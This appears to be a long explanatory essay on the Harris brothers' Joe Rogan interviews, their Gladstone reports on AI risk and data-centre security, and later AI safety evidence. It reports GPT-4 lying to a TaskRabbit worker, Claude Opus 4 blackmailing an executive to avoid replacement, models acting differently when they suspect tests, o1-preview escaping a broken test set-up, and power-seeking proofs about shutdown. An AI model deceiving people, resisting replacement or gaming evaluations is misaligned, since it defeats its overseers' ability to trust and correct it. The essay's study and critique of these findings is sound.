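| Hiding that it was an AI, and the excuse | GPT-4 |
| Five-star review and 10 per cent tip | GPT-4 |

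GPT-4 therefore came up with the lie itself. The researchers had asked it to write down its reasoning before it acted, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The false name in the prompt may have nudged it towards pretending to be human, but nobody had told it to deceive the worker. This is evidence that a model given a goal can resort to deception on its own to achieve it.

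The CAPTCHA test isn't evidence that GPT-4 wanted to escape or could have. The final CAPTCHA expired before GPT-4 submitted the answer, and the researcher ended the test. ARC found early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at copying themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. *ARC Evals new report* describes later tests with less human help, in which the released version completed three more tasks than an early one. ARC still thought casual users were highly unlikely to get GPT-4 or Claude close to surviving on its own unless they could train the model further.

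### Claude and the pizza toppings

The brothers told Rogan that Claude 2 had noticed a planted sentence about burgers and realised that someone was testing it. The model was Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, and the sentence was about pizza. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* describes Opus as the company's most capable model at the time. The mistakes do not change the point of the story, but they make it seem older than it was, since the interview took place only two months after the model's release.

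In the test, called "needle in a haystack", researchers hide one sentence in a large collection of unrelated documents and ask a question that only this sentence can answer. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude 3 knew when researchers were testing it* reproduces a post by Alex Albert, who worked at Anthropic. Albert's team had hidden a sentence saying that the best pizza topping was figs, prosciutto and goat cheese, according to an "International Pizza Connoisseurs Association". Opus found the sentence, added that it seemed "very out of place" among the other documents, and suggested that someone might have inserted it as a joke or to test whether Opus was paying attention.

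Albert wrote that he had never seen a language model do this. He said the model "seemed to suspect" a test, which is weaker than the headline's "knew." The planted sentence was very conspicuous, and most human readers would have suspected a test too. Opus gave the right answer and mentioned its doubts. A model that noticed a test, behaved well for that reason and didn't mention it would be much more worrying, but one remark about pizza can't show whether any model does this.

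### Rant mode

The brothers' fifth story was that GPT-4, if asked to repeat the word "company" over and over, would eventually break off and write about itself and how it was suffering. They said people in the industry called this "rant mode", and that engineers at one or more of the top labs had quarterly targets for reducing it.

Researchers have confirmed that repetition can disrupt a chatbot's output. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, published in November 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and produced other text, some of it copied word for word from its training data, including people's contact details. "Company" was one of the words that worked best. The researchers extracted more than ten thousand passages for about $200. But their finding was about privacy,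 and they did not report that the model complained of suffering.

The complaints are probably a fairly mundane result of how language models are trained. Developers first train a model to continue all sorts of text, then to act as an assistant in conversations. A page with the same word a thousand times is so unlike a conversation that the assistant training may stop working, and the model goes back to continuing text. Its training text included a great deal of fiction about miserable machines, so it may well produce more. This does not prove that the model feels nothing, but a complaint in these circumstances is very weak evidence that it feels anything.

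No lab appears to have published the kind of quarterly target the brothers described, and they did not name one. Their claim is plausible, since a company that sells a chatbot has an obvious reason to stop it from frightening customers. Even if a target existed, it would not show that the company thought its model was suffering. Listeners had no way to tell that published research gave some support to the reports of strange behaviour, while the claim about targets rested entirely on what the brothers had heard.

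### The power-seeking theorem

The Action Plan's summary uses none of these stories to support its opening claim about catastrophic risk. Its references for that claim include a 2019 paper by Turner and colleagues, which contains a mathematical version of the last step. Some researchers expected very intelligent systems to seek power, while others, including Yann LeCun, thought this confused machines with people. Turner and colleagues wanted to see what they could prove about whether such systems would seek power.

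They used a standard model of decision-making called a Markov decision process, which has a finite list of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy always picks the actions that collect the most reward.

A simplified example shows why such a policy would usually avoid being switched off. Suppose a robot will end up in one of a hundred states and stay there forever. One of them is "off", and the robot can reach the other 99 only by staying on. If the rewards are random, each state is equally likely to be the best, so being switched off is best only one time in a hundred.

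The proof starts with any reward function that makes "off" the best state and swaps the reward for "off" with the reward for another state, which makes staying on best. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has at least one counterpart that favours staying on, and in this example it has 99. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for environments with the right kind of symmetry.

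They also give power an exact definition, as the average success an agent could have from a state across many possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards. γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values the next moment compared with the present one. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state where the agent can stay or move permanently to a second state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

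Power in this sense can be harmless. The same mathematics suggests that a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break it immediately, because breaking it is irreversible and would leave the robot with fewer options.

#### What the theorem assumes

The result applies to optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues point out that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. They also assume that the agent can see the full state of its environment, which isn't true of most real tasks. The shutdown result also requires an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that mainly maximized reward over the next few minutes might not act to prevent a later shutdown.

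The word "most" is the hardest part to apply to real AI, because it refers to all the ways to shuffle rewards among states, and no developer would choose most of those. Most arrangements of letters are not words, but this doesn't mean a writer will probably produce gibberish. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers "usually try to specify a good reward function", but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

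They also wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking would take power away from others. Edouard Harris, the plan's lead author, later studied this question. In 2022 he published a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, along with software that calculates the paper's measure of power. He simulated two agents on small grids of squares, one representing a human and the other an AI that learns faster. Even when their goals were unrelated, positions that gave one agent more power tended to give the other less. The simulations are too simple to predict how people and real AI systems will interact, but they show that Harris knew the theorem in detail.

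#### What Turner thought later

A follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It covers any decision-making method that someone could redirect towards other outcomes by changing a setting, such as the reward function. This includes many imperfect agents, which makes the result more relevant to real systems.

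*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, still applies the prediction only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". The CoinRun character did not optimize its reward function, since it ran past the coin that would have earned it the reward. The link between the third and fourth steps of the brothers' argument is therefore weaker than it seems. If training can produce a goal that nobody intended, we can't tell from a count of reward functions which goal the system will learn or how single-mindedly it will pursue it.

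Turner came to think that people were making too much of the 2019 result. *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner's essay of July 2022, argued that reward changes how a network behaves but need not become something the network tries to obtain. Turner later wrote of fantasising about retracting the 2019 paper, while still standing by its 2022 follow-up. In March 2024, the month Gladstone published its plan, Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* rejected counting possible goals as a way to predict what trained networks will do, but did not dismiss every danger from AI.

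OpenAI also relied on this work, writing in GPT-4's safety document that "power-seeking is optimal for most reward functions and many types of agents" without mentioning how the researchers had counted. But the theorem is a poor reference for the plan's claim that AI is already creating risks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction, because Turner and colleagues made "no claims about when large-scale AI power-seeking behavior could become plausible". They made a real contribution by showing that the worry about power-seeking AI does not depend on imagining machines as people, but experiments are needed to find out whether trained models seek power.

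### What newer tests have found

Experimenters have since tested trained models for this danger. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which a model managed email at an invented company. The model read that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it with another system. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of the runs. This shows that a trained language model can take harmful action to avoid being replaced, even if nobody has rewarded it for survival. The figure does not measure how often a model would do this in an ordinary office, because Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement.

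In one version of the same study, Anthropic asked Claude to first consider whether the situation was real. Claude chose blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was in a test. A developer that saw only the second group would have thought the model much safer than it was.

Models have become fairly good at telling tests from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using records of both. Given one record of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. That autumn, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had voiced suspicion that it was being tested in roughly 13 per cent of the conversations in an automated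 safety check. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

The pizza story was therefore a better warning than the evidence available in May 2024 justified. Gladstone was also right to caution the government against relying too heavily on tests.

A model's written reasoning can also reveal misbehaviour, as it did when GPT-4 wrote down its plan to lie. The evidence was encouraging in 2025. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) summarises experiments in which models received clues that they could use only by reasoning in writing. The reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using a clue.

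Those results came from 2025 models. A newer model that does more of its reasoning without writing it down would give a monitor less to read.

#### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, which grew out of the team that ran the TaskRabbit test, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its models in October 2026 (*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against its intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training methods.

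The same people had found GPT-4 safe in 2023 for much the same reason, its limited abilities, but that reason is less reassuring now that such limits are disappearing. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

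#### Looking inside the models

If researchers could read a model's aims directly from its weights, it would matter less whether the model recognised a test. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do, hope to make this possible. For years most of them believed that a single neuron, the network's basic unit, usually represents several unrelated ideas, which makes it very hard to understand.

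Recent results are more encouraging. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative signals are counted separately. A month later, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated ideas at once. If these findings hold for other models, they will make networks easier to study. But a researcher who knows what each neuron responds to still has to work out how millions of them combine to produce a decision. Nobody can yet inspect a frontier model and certify that it has no dangerous aims.

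### Two forecasts

The brothers told Rogan that people at the labs expected human-level AI in two to four years, or between May 2026 and May 2028. That was sooner than the Action Plan suggested. It said all the frontier labs had declared that they intended or expected to reach AGI "by the end of this decade or earlier".

Progress has been fast enough to keep the forecast plausible. METR measures a model by the length of the programming tasks it completes about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the figure as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling about every five months.

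Programming tasks with a clear right answer suit AI better than most work does, so the trend does not show that a model could do a person's whole job. The window runs until May 2028.

The second forecast came true in November 2026, when AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The brothers had relayed a bet by Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that this would happen. The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, and implies that the prime numbers are spread out about as regularly as they could be. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it, and in 2024 many people would have thought Scott's bet absurd.

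## The 2025 report and the brothers' return to the show

In 2024, the brothers' contacts expected AI to match people by 2028. If it did, the labs would probably keep making it more capable. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) asked how the US government could back a secure project to build superintelligence before China does. They define superintelligence as AI significantly more capable than people at every task. They published the report on 22 April 2025 and returned to The Joe Rogan Experience three days later for episode 2311.

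Others had already proposed such a project. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher OpenAI had dismissed, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting that the government would eventually take charge of the work. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, in a passage that the Middle East Institute quotes. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, from SCSP, a Washington think tank founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt, makes the same comparison.

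The brothers did not argue for or against starting a project. They wanted to find out what would make one fail.

### A year of looking for weak points

During the 12-month investigation, the brothers interviewed more than a hundred people, including lab researchers, data-centre builders, constitutional lawyers and former hackers for intelligence agencies. They also interviewed veterans of the American military's most secretive special forces units who had experience attacking well-defended sites. In November 2024 a team of these veterans toured a data centre with the brothers and looked for ways to disable it.

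Asterisks replace many passages in the public version. Perrigo reported in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that, according to the authors, the full text had circulated inside the Trump White House. The redactions are reasonable because many of the missing passages describe methods of attack, but they prevent the public from checking some of the most important claims.

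#### Data centres and their parts

The cheapest attack the veterans described would cost about $20,000 and disable a data centre worth $2 billion. The centre's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Protection would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. If the equipment loses its value evenly over five years, six idle months would cost the owner $200 million, so a $300,000 fix is worth buying if the chance of an attack is more than about 0.15 per cent, even if superintelligence never arrives.

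Attackers could also tamper with parts before they reach the building. Servers contain a small chip called a baseboard management controller, which monitors temperature and power and keeps running when the main machine is off. Whoever controls this chip has privileged access to the server. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes 70 per cent of these chips. Harris and Harris expect that Chinese spies are already trying to infiltrate the company, but give no evidence that anybody has succeeded.

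Their other worry about Taiwan is packaging, the step that joins AI chips to memory and power on one board. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, has a plant in Arizona that they estimate could produce the equivalent of 11.5 million H100s a year if it made nothing else. But TSMC did almost all of its packaging in Taiwan, and a new American packaging plant was not due until 2028.

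These dates are a problem for the brothers' plan. One security expert who often works with the labs told them that even SL4, the second-highest of RAND's security levels, would take 18 months to two years to reach. The highest level would almost certainly require new buildings. The brothers concede that if superintelligence came within about two years, many of the new factories would open too late to matter. They argue that if it took decades, the chips and power plants would still be useful for ordinary AI, much as the internet later used the fibre-optic cables from the dot-com boom.

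#### Labs and insiders

The brothers' boldest claim is that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab. They rely heavily on the judgement of former officials, including one from the defence department with long experience of catching spies. They also cite lab insiders as saying that foreign states were "regularly" stealing the weights of leading models, a claim that goes beyond the public record.

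A former OpenAI researcher described two specific security flaws to them. One could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out unnoticed. The researcher said managers knew about the flaws but did not fix them for months. OpenAI told Perrigo the claims "appear outdated" and that it had a rigorous security programme.

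The brothers also told Perrigo about two attacks on AI data centres, without naming the companies. In one, the attackers stole intellectual property. The other failed, but could have shut the centre for months. OECD's *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025), an entry in a database that sorts news stories about AI, lists the report as a hazard rather than an incident, on the grounds that no actual harm had occurred. If the brothers' account of the first attack is right, the theft was an actual harm and the report should have been listed as an incident.

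Outside specialists shared the general worry. Greg Allen, who had doubted the training ban in 2024, told Perrigo that Chinese intelligence was far more capable than the criminal gangs that had already broken into Nvidia. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the new data centres are "not on track" to withstand advanced attacks by states. War on the Rocks (2025), a defence-policy site, praised the brothers' "extraordinary inside access", but its article repeats their findings without confirming them.

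A senior researcher told the brothers that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad and that a "pretty high portion" of lab employees were Chinese nationals. The brothers want a national project to vet staff intensively, monitor their communications and remove those who fail. They also want faster clearances for foreigners, because they accept that the project would need them.

### How the brothers' advice changed

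| | Action Plan, 2024 | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes charge | A new regulator | Probably the Energy Department, supported by the security services, with companies doing the technical work |
| Largest training runs | Illegal until the regulator raises the limit | Allowed inside a secure project, with approval from several leaders |
| China | A treaty and an international agency | Delay its progress, and consider agreements only when technology can verify them |
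| Chip exports | Allow some sales if the chips can reveal large training runs | Allow sales only to approved buyers |
| Security at the labs | Inadequate | Somewhat better, but still inadequate against states |
| Loss of control | One of two main dangers | A danger that could make winning the race worthless |

The biggest change is that the 2025 report would slow down only China, whereas the Action Plan would have slowed everyone down. Harris and Harris want America to delay Chinese work by "any means necessary", secure its own labs, and only then push ahead. The published version contains no licensing scheme. The brothers describe regulation mostly as an obstacle, and they blame environmental rules in particular for increasing the time it takes to build a gas power plant from just over two years to between five and seven.

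The brothers remained worried about losing control of AI. They asked 12 current or former lab researchers how likely people were to lose control of a superintelligence once it was built, and typical answers ranged from 10 to 80 per cent. Researchers with a financial stake in a lab gave much the same answers as those without one. This poll was better than the one for the Action Plan because the question was clearer and the brothers checked for an obvious source of bias, but 12 people is still a very small sample.

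They also gave a new example, an OpenAI test in which the model o1-preview had to retrieve text from a program that would not start because of a mistake by the testers. The model scanned the network, found another mistake in the set-up, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. Nobody had told it to leave its test environment, but it was pursuing the goal it had been given, so this is evidence of unexpected methods more than of a hostile aim.

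For these reasons, the brothers wanted the project to have whistleblower protections, the power to stop, and a senior official responsible for control. They also hoped that delaying China would give America the choice "not to build superintelligence at all".

#### Reasons for the change

The brothers explain their new interest in a national project, but not why they dropped licensing. Their contacts at the labs had come to see AI as "a national security technology first and foremost". They also reveal that the lab employee who had urged them to be "more ambitious" while they were researching the Action Plan wanted them to recommend nationalising frontier AI research, which they thought extreme at the time. On the podcast, Jeremie Harris added that they had met many of their new collaborators after finishing the first investigation. The 2025 report draws on saboteurs and spies, so it naturally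 pays more attention to sabotage and spying.

Politics probably mattered too. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and his administration wanted to deregulate, so a proposal for a new regulator had little chance. On the show, the brothers praised the new administration for taking "bigger swings" and criticised Biden's for failing to punish foreign attacks.

DeepSeek's R1, also released that January, was their best evidence that China could compete without stealing. But the 12 months of work must have begun around April 2024, well before the election or R1, so neither can explain why they chose the subject, though both may have influenced their recommendations. They also cite Aschenbrenner's essay and the commission's proposal, which both came out while they were working.

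### The second interview

Rogan began by asking what time it was on the doomsday clock for AI, according to the transcript in Speak's *#2311*. Jeremie Harris answered with METR's measure of task length, which had reached an hour and was doubling every four months. At that rate, it would reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, in the autumn of 2027, after between seven and eight doublings. METR had also found that task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and at that slower rate it would reach a month of work in 2029.

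#### The wooden seal

Edouard Harris then told a story about a Soviet listening device. In 1945 Soviet children gave a carved wooden seal of the United States to the American ambassador in Moscow, who hung it in a private office. The seal contained a small metal chamber with an antenna and a thin membrane, but no battery. Soviet agents nearby aimed radio waves at it. Voices in the room made the membrane vibrate, which altered the reflected waves, and the agents could recover the conversation from them. When the Americans searched for bugs, the agents turned off their transmitter. The Americans did not find the device until 1952.

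Edouard used the story to show how far a determined state will go and how little an ordinary security check proves. The 2025 report describes a modern technique similar to the seal, a demonstration in which hackers worked out the design of a small AI model from the power its hardware used. A design takes up far less data than a full set of weights, but the brothers think some states may be able to steal weights by similar means.

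The brothers concluded from this that no fortress would be secure enough, and that America had to go on the offensive "from the beginning". They said a country cannot know whether its cyberweapons work until it uses them, and that rivals keep testing America because nothing happens to them when they do. The seal supports their doubts about fortresses but not their argument for attacking, because the Americans could have found the device by looking for the right thing, and a counterattack would not have told them where it was.

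One of their examples of unpunished sabotage was also doubtful. Edouard said that emergency phone lines had failed in four states at once and that officials had called it an accident before anyone could investigate. He may have meant the April 2024 failures in Nebraska, Nevada, South Dakota and Texas. Lumen, the phone company involved in the first three states, blamed workers who had damaged a cable while putting up a light pole.

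The brothers made a stronger claim on air than in print about foreign funding of protests against power plants. In the report, former security officials say that China secretly funds some American environmental groups, which do not know where the money comes from. Edouard told Rogan that state officials had, as far as they could tell, traced foreign money to "every single" group opposing an energy project. He later said that this was not true in every case. Listeners could have concluded that opposition to a local power plant was usually the work of a foreign government.

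#### What Rogan said

Rogan was receptive to much of this. He called it "bananas" that Chinese nationals worked on such systems, and he suggested that foreign governments might be promoting green energy to slow America down. But when the brothers described Chinese spying, he asked whether America was spying on China too, and after the story of the seal he said, "Everyone's spying on everybody."

He also asked how progress could slow down if two superpowers were racing. Jeremie replied that the labs might run short of money, chips or electricity. His reply did not address the worry that a government project would speed up the race.

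### Would a project make things worse?

#### Speeding up the race

Harris and Harris accept that China would probably respond to an American project by accelerating its own, and they say the American project would use too much electricity to hide. But they argue that China is already trying about as hard as it can, citing a Chinese investment of one trillion yuan in AI, which they value at $275 billion after adjusting for lower prices in China.

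This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The money was what Bank of China, a state-owned bank, planned to lend and invest across the whole AI industry over five years. The price adjustment is also too generous for chips and machinery that China has to import. In August 2025 the Chinese government published an "AI Plus" plan that was mostly about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI. Chinese labs were competing hard, but that is different from a national race to build superintelligence, which an American project might provoke.

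The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues in *AI's False Gods* (2025) that talk of AGI lends "a veneer of inevitability" to the industry's plans, because if one company does not build it, another supposedly will. The paper does not discuss Gladstone, but the brothers apply the same reasoning to countries. Their case for a race depends on China being willing and able to build superintelligence soon, and they are more certain of this than their evidence justifies.

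#### Concentrating power

The brothers raise the second objection themselves. Whoever controlled a superintelligence might no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials or taxpayers, which even dictators depend on today. They propose requiring several people to approve major decisions, as with some uses of nuclear weapons. When Jeremie suggested this on the show, Rogan pointed out that those people could be "captured". Edouard agreed, and said the test was whether America could do credibly better than China.

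That is a low standard for a democracy. The report also doesn't resolve the conflict between secrecy, which requires a small group, and accountability, which requires outsiders who know what the group is doing. Leaving the work to private companies would not avoid the problem either. Several of the brothers' sources distrusted the head of one leading lab, and one said that OpenAI's board only pretended to oversee the company.

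#### Provoking sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out the third objection in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and advises Elon Musk's AI company, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain permanent dominance. It would spy on the rival's project, then hack it, and if necessary bomb its data centres. Since each power could do this to the others, none could safely rush towards superintelligence. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. On this view, a Manhattan Project would fail because rivals would attack and stop it. Schmidt's think tank had recommended projects on that model months earlier.

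Rogan raised much the same idea without naming the paper. After Edouard described Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing operators normal readings, Rogan said that if America did this to China, China would do the same. He asked whether the result would be "mutually assured technology destruction".

Jeremie answered that MAIM assumes a balance that does not exist. American data centres are full of Chinese parts, he said, so China can threaten them far more easily than America can threaten China's. He wanted America to build up its ability to attack until the two countries were even. The brothers also argue in the report that, even without a project, private labs will provoke sabotage as they get close to superintelligence.

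The brothers' point about imbalance is fair, but it supports Hendrycks and his co-authors' argument as much as their own. If China can disable American data centres cheaply, an American project is even less likely to succeed. If America catches up in sabotage, the result is the standoff that MAIM describes. The brothers propose securing the new data centres well enough to survive sabotage, but they also say that perfect security is impossible. The imbalance is also hard to judge, because the brothers heard about it from unnamed specialists, and most experts attribute Stuxnet, the brothers' main example of successful sabotage, to America and Israel.

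The brothers rejected one alternative, a deal with China. They wrote that no national security professional they had spoken to took the idea seriously, and they cited Russia's violation of a missile treaty and China's refusal to discuss its nuclear build-up. But they wanted funding for chips that could prove how their owner was using them, so that a treaty would not depend on trust. The chip proposal is the clearest holdover from the Action Plan's international proposals.

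### After the interview

The brothers discussed their findings on other programmes, including The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Securing Superintelligence*. Gladstone won its Air Force contract in June 2025. Mark Beall, their former co-author, moved from his super PAC to the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group concerned with AGI. On 25 June he testified before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He wanted America to win the contest for commercial and military AI, but he warned against a separate race to a superintelligence that nobody could control. The brothers shared that fear but still thought America had to stay ahead.

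*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published that July, contains some similar ideas. It begins by saying that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and recommends high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, quicker environmental permits, and keeping rival states' technology out of AI infrastructure. Many other groups had asked for the same things, so the resemblance does not show that Gladstone influenced the plan.

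In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses the Energy Department's laboratories and supercomputers to speed up scientific research with AI. In his order, he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The brothers had thought the Energy Department was the most likely home for a national project, but the mission is about science, and private companies still build the most capable models. The next month Trump went against the brothers' advice on chips by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200, a more powerful successor to the H100, to approved customers in China.

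## How the national-security case fared with Rogan and his audience

In May 2024 the brothers went on Rogan's show and called for a new federal regulator. Rogan distrusts the federal government and had spent much of the pandemic disputing official health advice. By 2025 the brothers had stopped asking for licences.

His distrust does not follow party lines. Fortune (2025) notes that he endorsed Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, before he endorsed Donald Trump, and that he wants a "strong social safety net" even though many of his followers are conservatives. Wanting a safety net implies accepting that the government can run large programmes, so the brothers only had to convince Rogan that some officials could be trusted with AI.

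### How the brothers made their case

The brothers praised the officials they had worked with as capable and conceded that regulatory agencies "suck". The concession was shrewd, because it gave listeners who already thought so less to argue with. But the officials who had impressed them worked mainly on national security, and a licensing agency would need different staff with different habits. A sceptic could believe everything the brothers said about counter-proliferation experts and still expect the new agency to be slow, timid or too close to the companies it licensed.

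The brothers also distanced themselves from effective altruism and said its donors had not funded them. This mattered more than usual that spring because Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had been the movement's best-known donor, had received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud two months earlier. Many people in technology also blamed effective altruists for the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI.

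Their start-up also gave them credibility. Founders who have been through Y Combinator are hard to dismiss as people who dislike technology or have never had to pay employees. Their experience was a good reason to believe they understood how technology companies behave under pressure, but it didn't support what they had heard about spies.

Their most ambitious political argument was that AI could end the link between a free citizenry and a strong country. Most of the richest and most powerful countries of the past two centuries let their people trade, argue and invent fairly freely. One common explanation is that a modern economy depends on what millions of people know and choose to do, so a government that frightens them loses inventions and tax revenue. If machines did most of the inventing and other work, a dictator could oppress people without weakening the country.

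Political scientists have noticed something similar in countries that depend on oil revenue. Their governments need less from taxpayers, and many give them little say. The comparison makes the brothers' argument plausible, but some oil producers, such as Norway, are democracies, so the outcome also depends on the institutions a country has before the money arrives.

This argument suited Rogan because it began from a fear of state power. But if AI lets any government stop relying on its citizens, Americans have reason to worry about Washington as well as Beijing, and a new agency with emergency powers over AI might look like part of the problem. The brothers could reply that unregulated companies would have the same power with less accountability, but listeners would still have to weigh the two dangers, and the argument alone does not settle who should be in charge.

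### How Rogan responded

Several of Rogan's responses took the conversation away from security. He wanted to know whether an AI system could suffer and whether people were creating a new form of life, which were natural questions after the brothers' story about a chatbot that complained of suffering. Someone who thinks of AI as a weapon will ask who has it and how to keep it from enemies. Rogan was asking about it as a possible life form, which may lead people to ask what they owe it, or to wonder whether it will simply replace them whatever the government does.

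Rogan also brought up the FBI and the Twitter Files, internal documents that Elon Musk gave to a group of journalists after buying the company in 2022. The files include messages in which FBI staff pointed out posts and accounts that might break Twitter's rules. Critics saw this as indirect censorship, while the company's former managers said they had made their own decisions. The brothers had warned about a foreign state using AI to manipulate Americans, but the Twitter Files are about American officials and what Americans may read, which gives people a reason to suspect the government rather than look to it for protection.

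The conversation also included jokes about UFOs, a favourite topic of the show. The jokes were harmless, but many of Rogan's conversations about UFOs start from the assumption that officials are hiding something important, and a State Department study of a secretive industry can easily prompt the same suspicion.

Rogan did take up the point about capable officials, speaking approvingly of "the part of the government that's good". That was a considerable concession from him and close to what the brothers needed, but praising certain people did not commit him to licences, liability or an agency. At the end he said he felt "slightly optimistic", perhaps because he thought the proposals would work, or perhaps because he had just spent two hours with two friendly, intelligent guests who were trying to fix the problem.

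The brothers got a friendly hearing for the idea that some officials understood AI, but no clear endorsement of their main proposal. Rogan was more interested in the national-security material when they returned in 2025.

### What he has said since

Rogan's later remarks were inconsistent. In November 2024, six months after the Harris interview, he interviewed Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who welcomed Trump's election partly because he opposed the Biden administration's approach to regulating AI. Rogan seemed broadly to agree with him, so any sympathy for regulation that Rogan took from the Harris interview had not made him resistant to arguments against it.

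In June 2025, Rogan was appalled to learn that Congress might stop the states from regulating AI for ten years. The House had put the ban into a large tax and spending bill. Andreessen's side had wanted something similar, arguing that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down.

Some on the right agreed with him. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she had not known about the provision when she voted for the bill and would have voted no if she had. Platformer wrote in *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* that "even the right is starting to get nervous". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

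The brothers had returned to the show only two months before, but they may not have been the reason for Rogan's dismay. He had talked to many people about AI, including Sam Altman in October 2023 and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two prominent critics of the technology industry, that December. A simpler explanation is that a person who distrusts Washington has every reason to object when it forbids states to pass laws. His objection is good evidence that he did not want AI left entirely alone, but he could oppose the ban without trusting a federal licensing agency, so his dismay is poor evidence that he wanted what the Action Plan proposed.

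By September 2026, Rogan was expressing both hope and alarm about AI within the same two weeks. He told the physicist Carlo Rovelli of his "crazy hope" that people would "farm off" government work to AI, including relations with other countries and perhaps decisions about war. Scribner (2026), in *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars*, reports that Rogan thought human leaders had done disastrously at this work, though he also called an AI takeover "horrifying". Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, a group that wants more human control over AI, responded that AI was "a tool, not a governing authority".

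Later that month, Rogan told the comedian Sam Morril, "I think we're in trouble." *Controversial Podcaster Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI* (West, 2026) quotes him as saying that people shrugged when AI systems broke into websites, and asking, "what about when they take over the power grid?" His comments were similar to what the brothers had told him about cyberattacks and loss of control. But he also had more recent reasons to worry. Two labs had admitted over the summer that their models had broken into real computers, and Jacob Coxon had recently attacked OpenAI and Anthropic in public.

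Distrust of politicians can explain both remarks, since it can make a person wary of an AI regulator and also drawn to the idea of a machine that would govern better. The brothers had tried to counter that distrust by showing Rogan that some officials were good at their jobs. His hope for government by AI suggests that, two years later, he still had a low opinion of the people who made the biggest decisions.

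### Who was listening

Edison Research, a company that surveys podcast audiences, found in 2024 that about 80 per cent of Rogan's listeners were men and about half were between 18 and 34. Roughly a third called themselves independents, slightly fewer were Republicans, and just over a quarter were Democrats, so the audience was less Republican than its reputation. According to The Daily Beast, people widely credited Rogan and similar podcasters with helping Trump reach younger men in the 2024 election.

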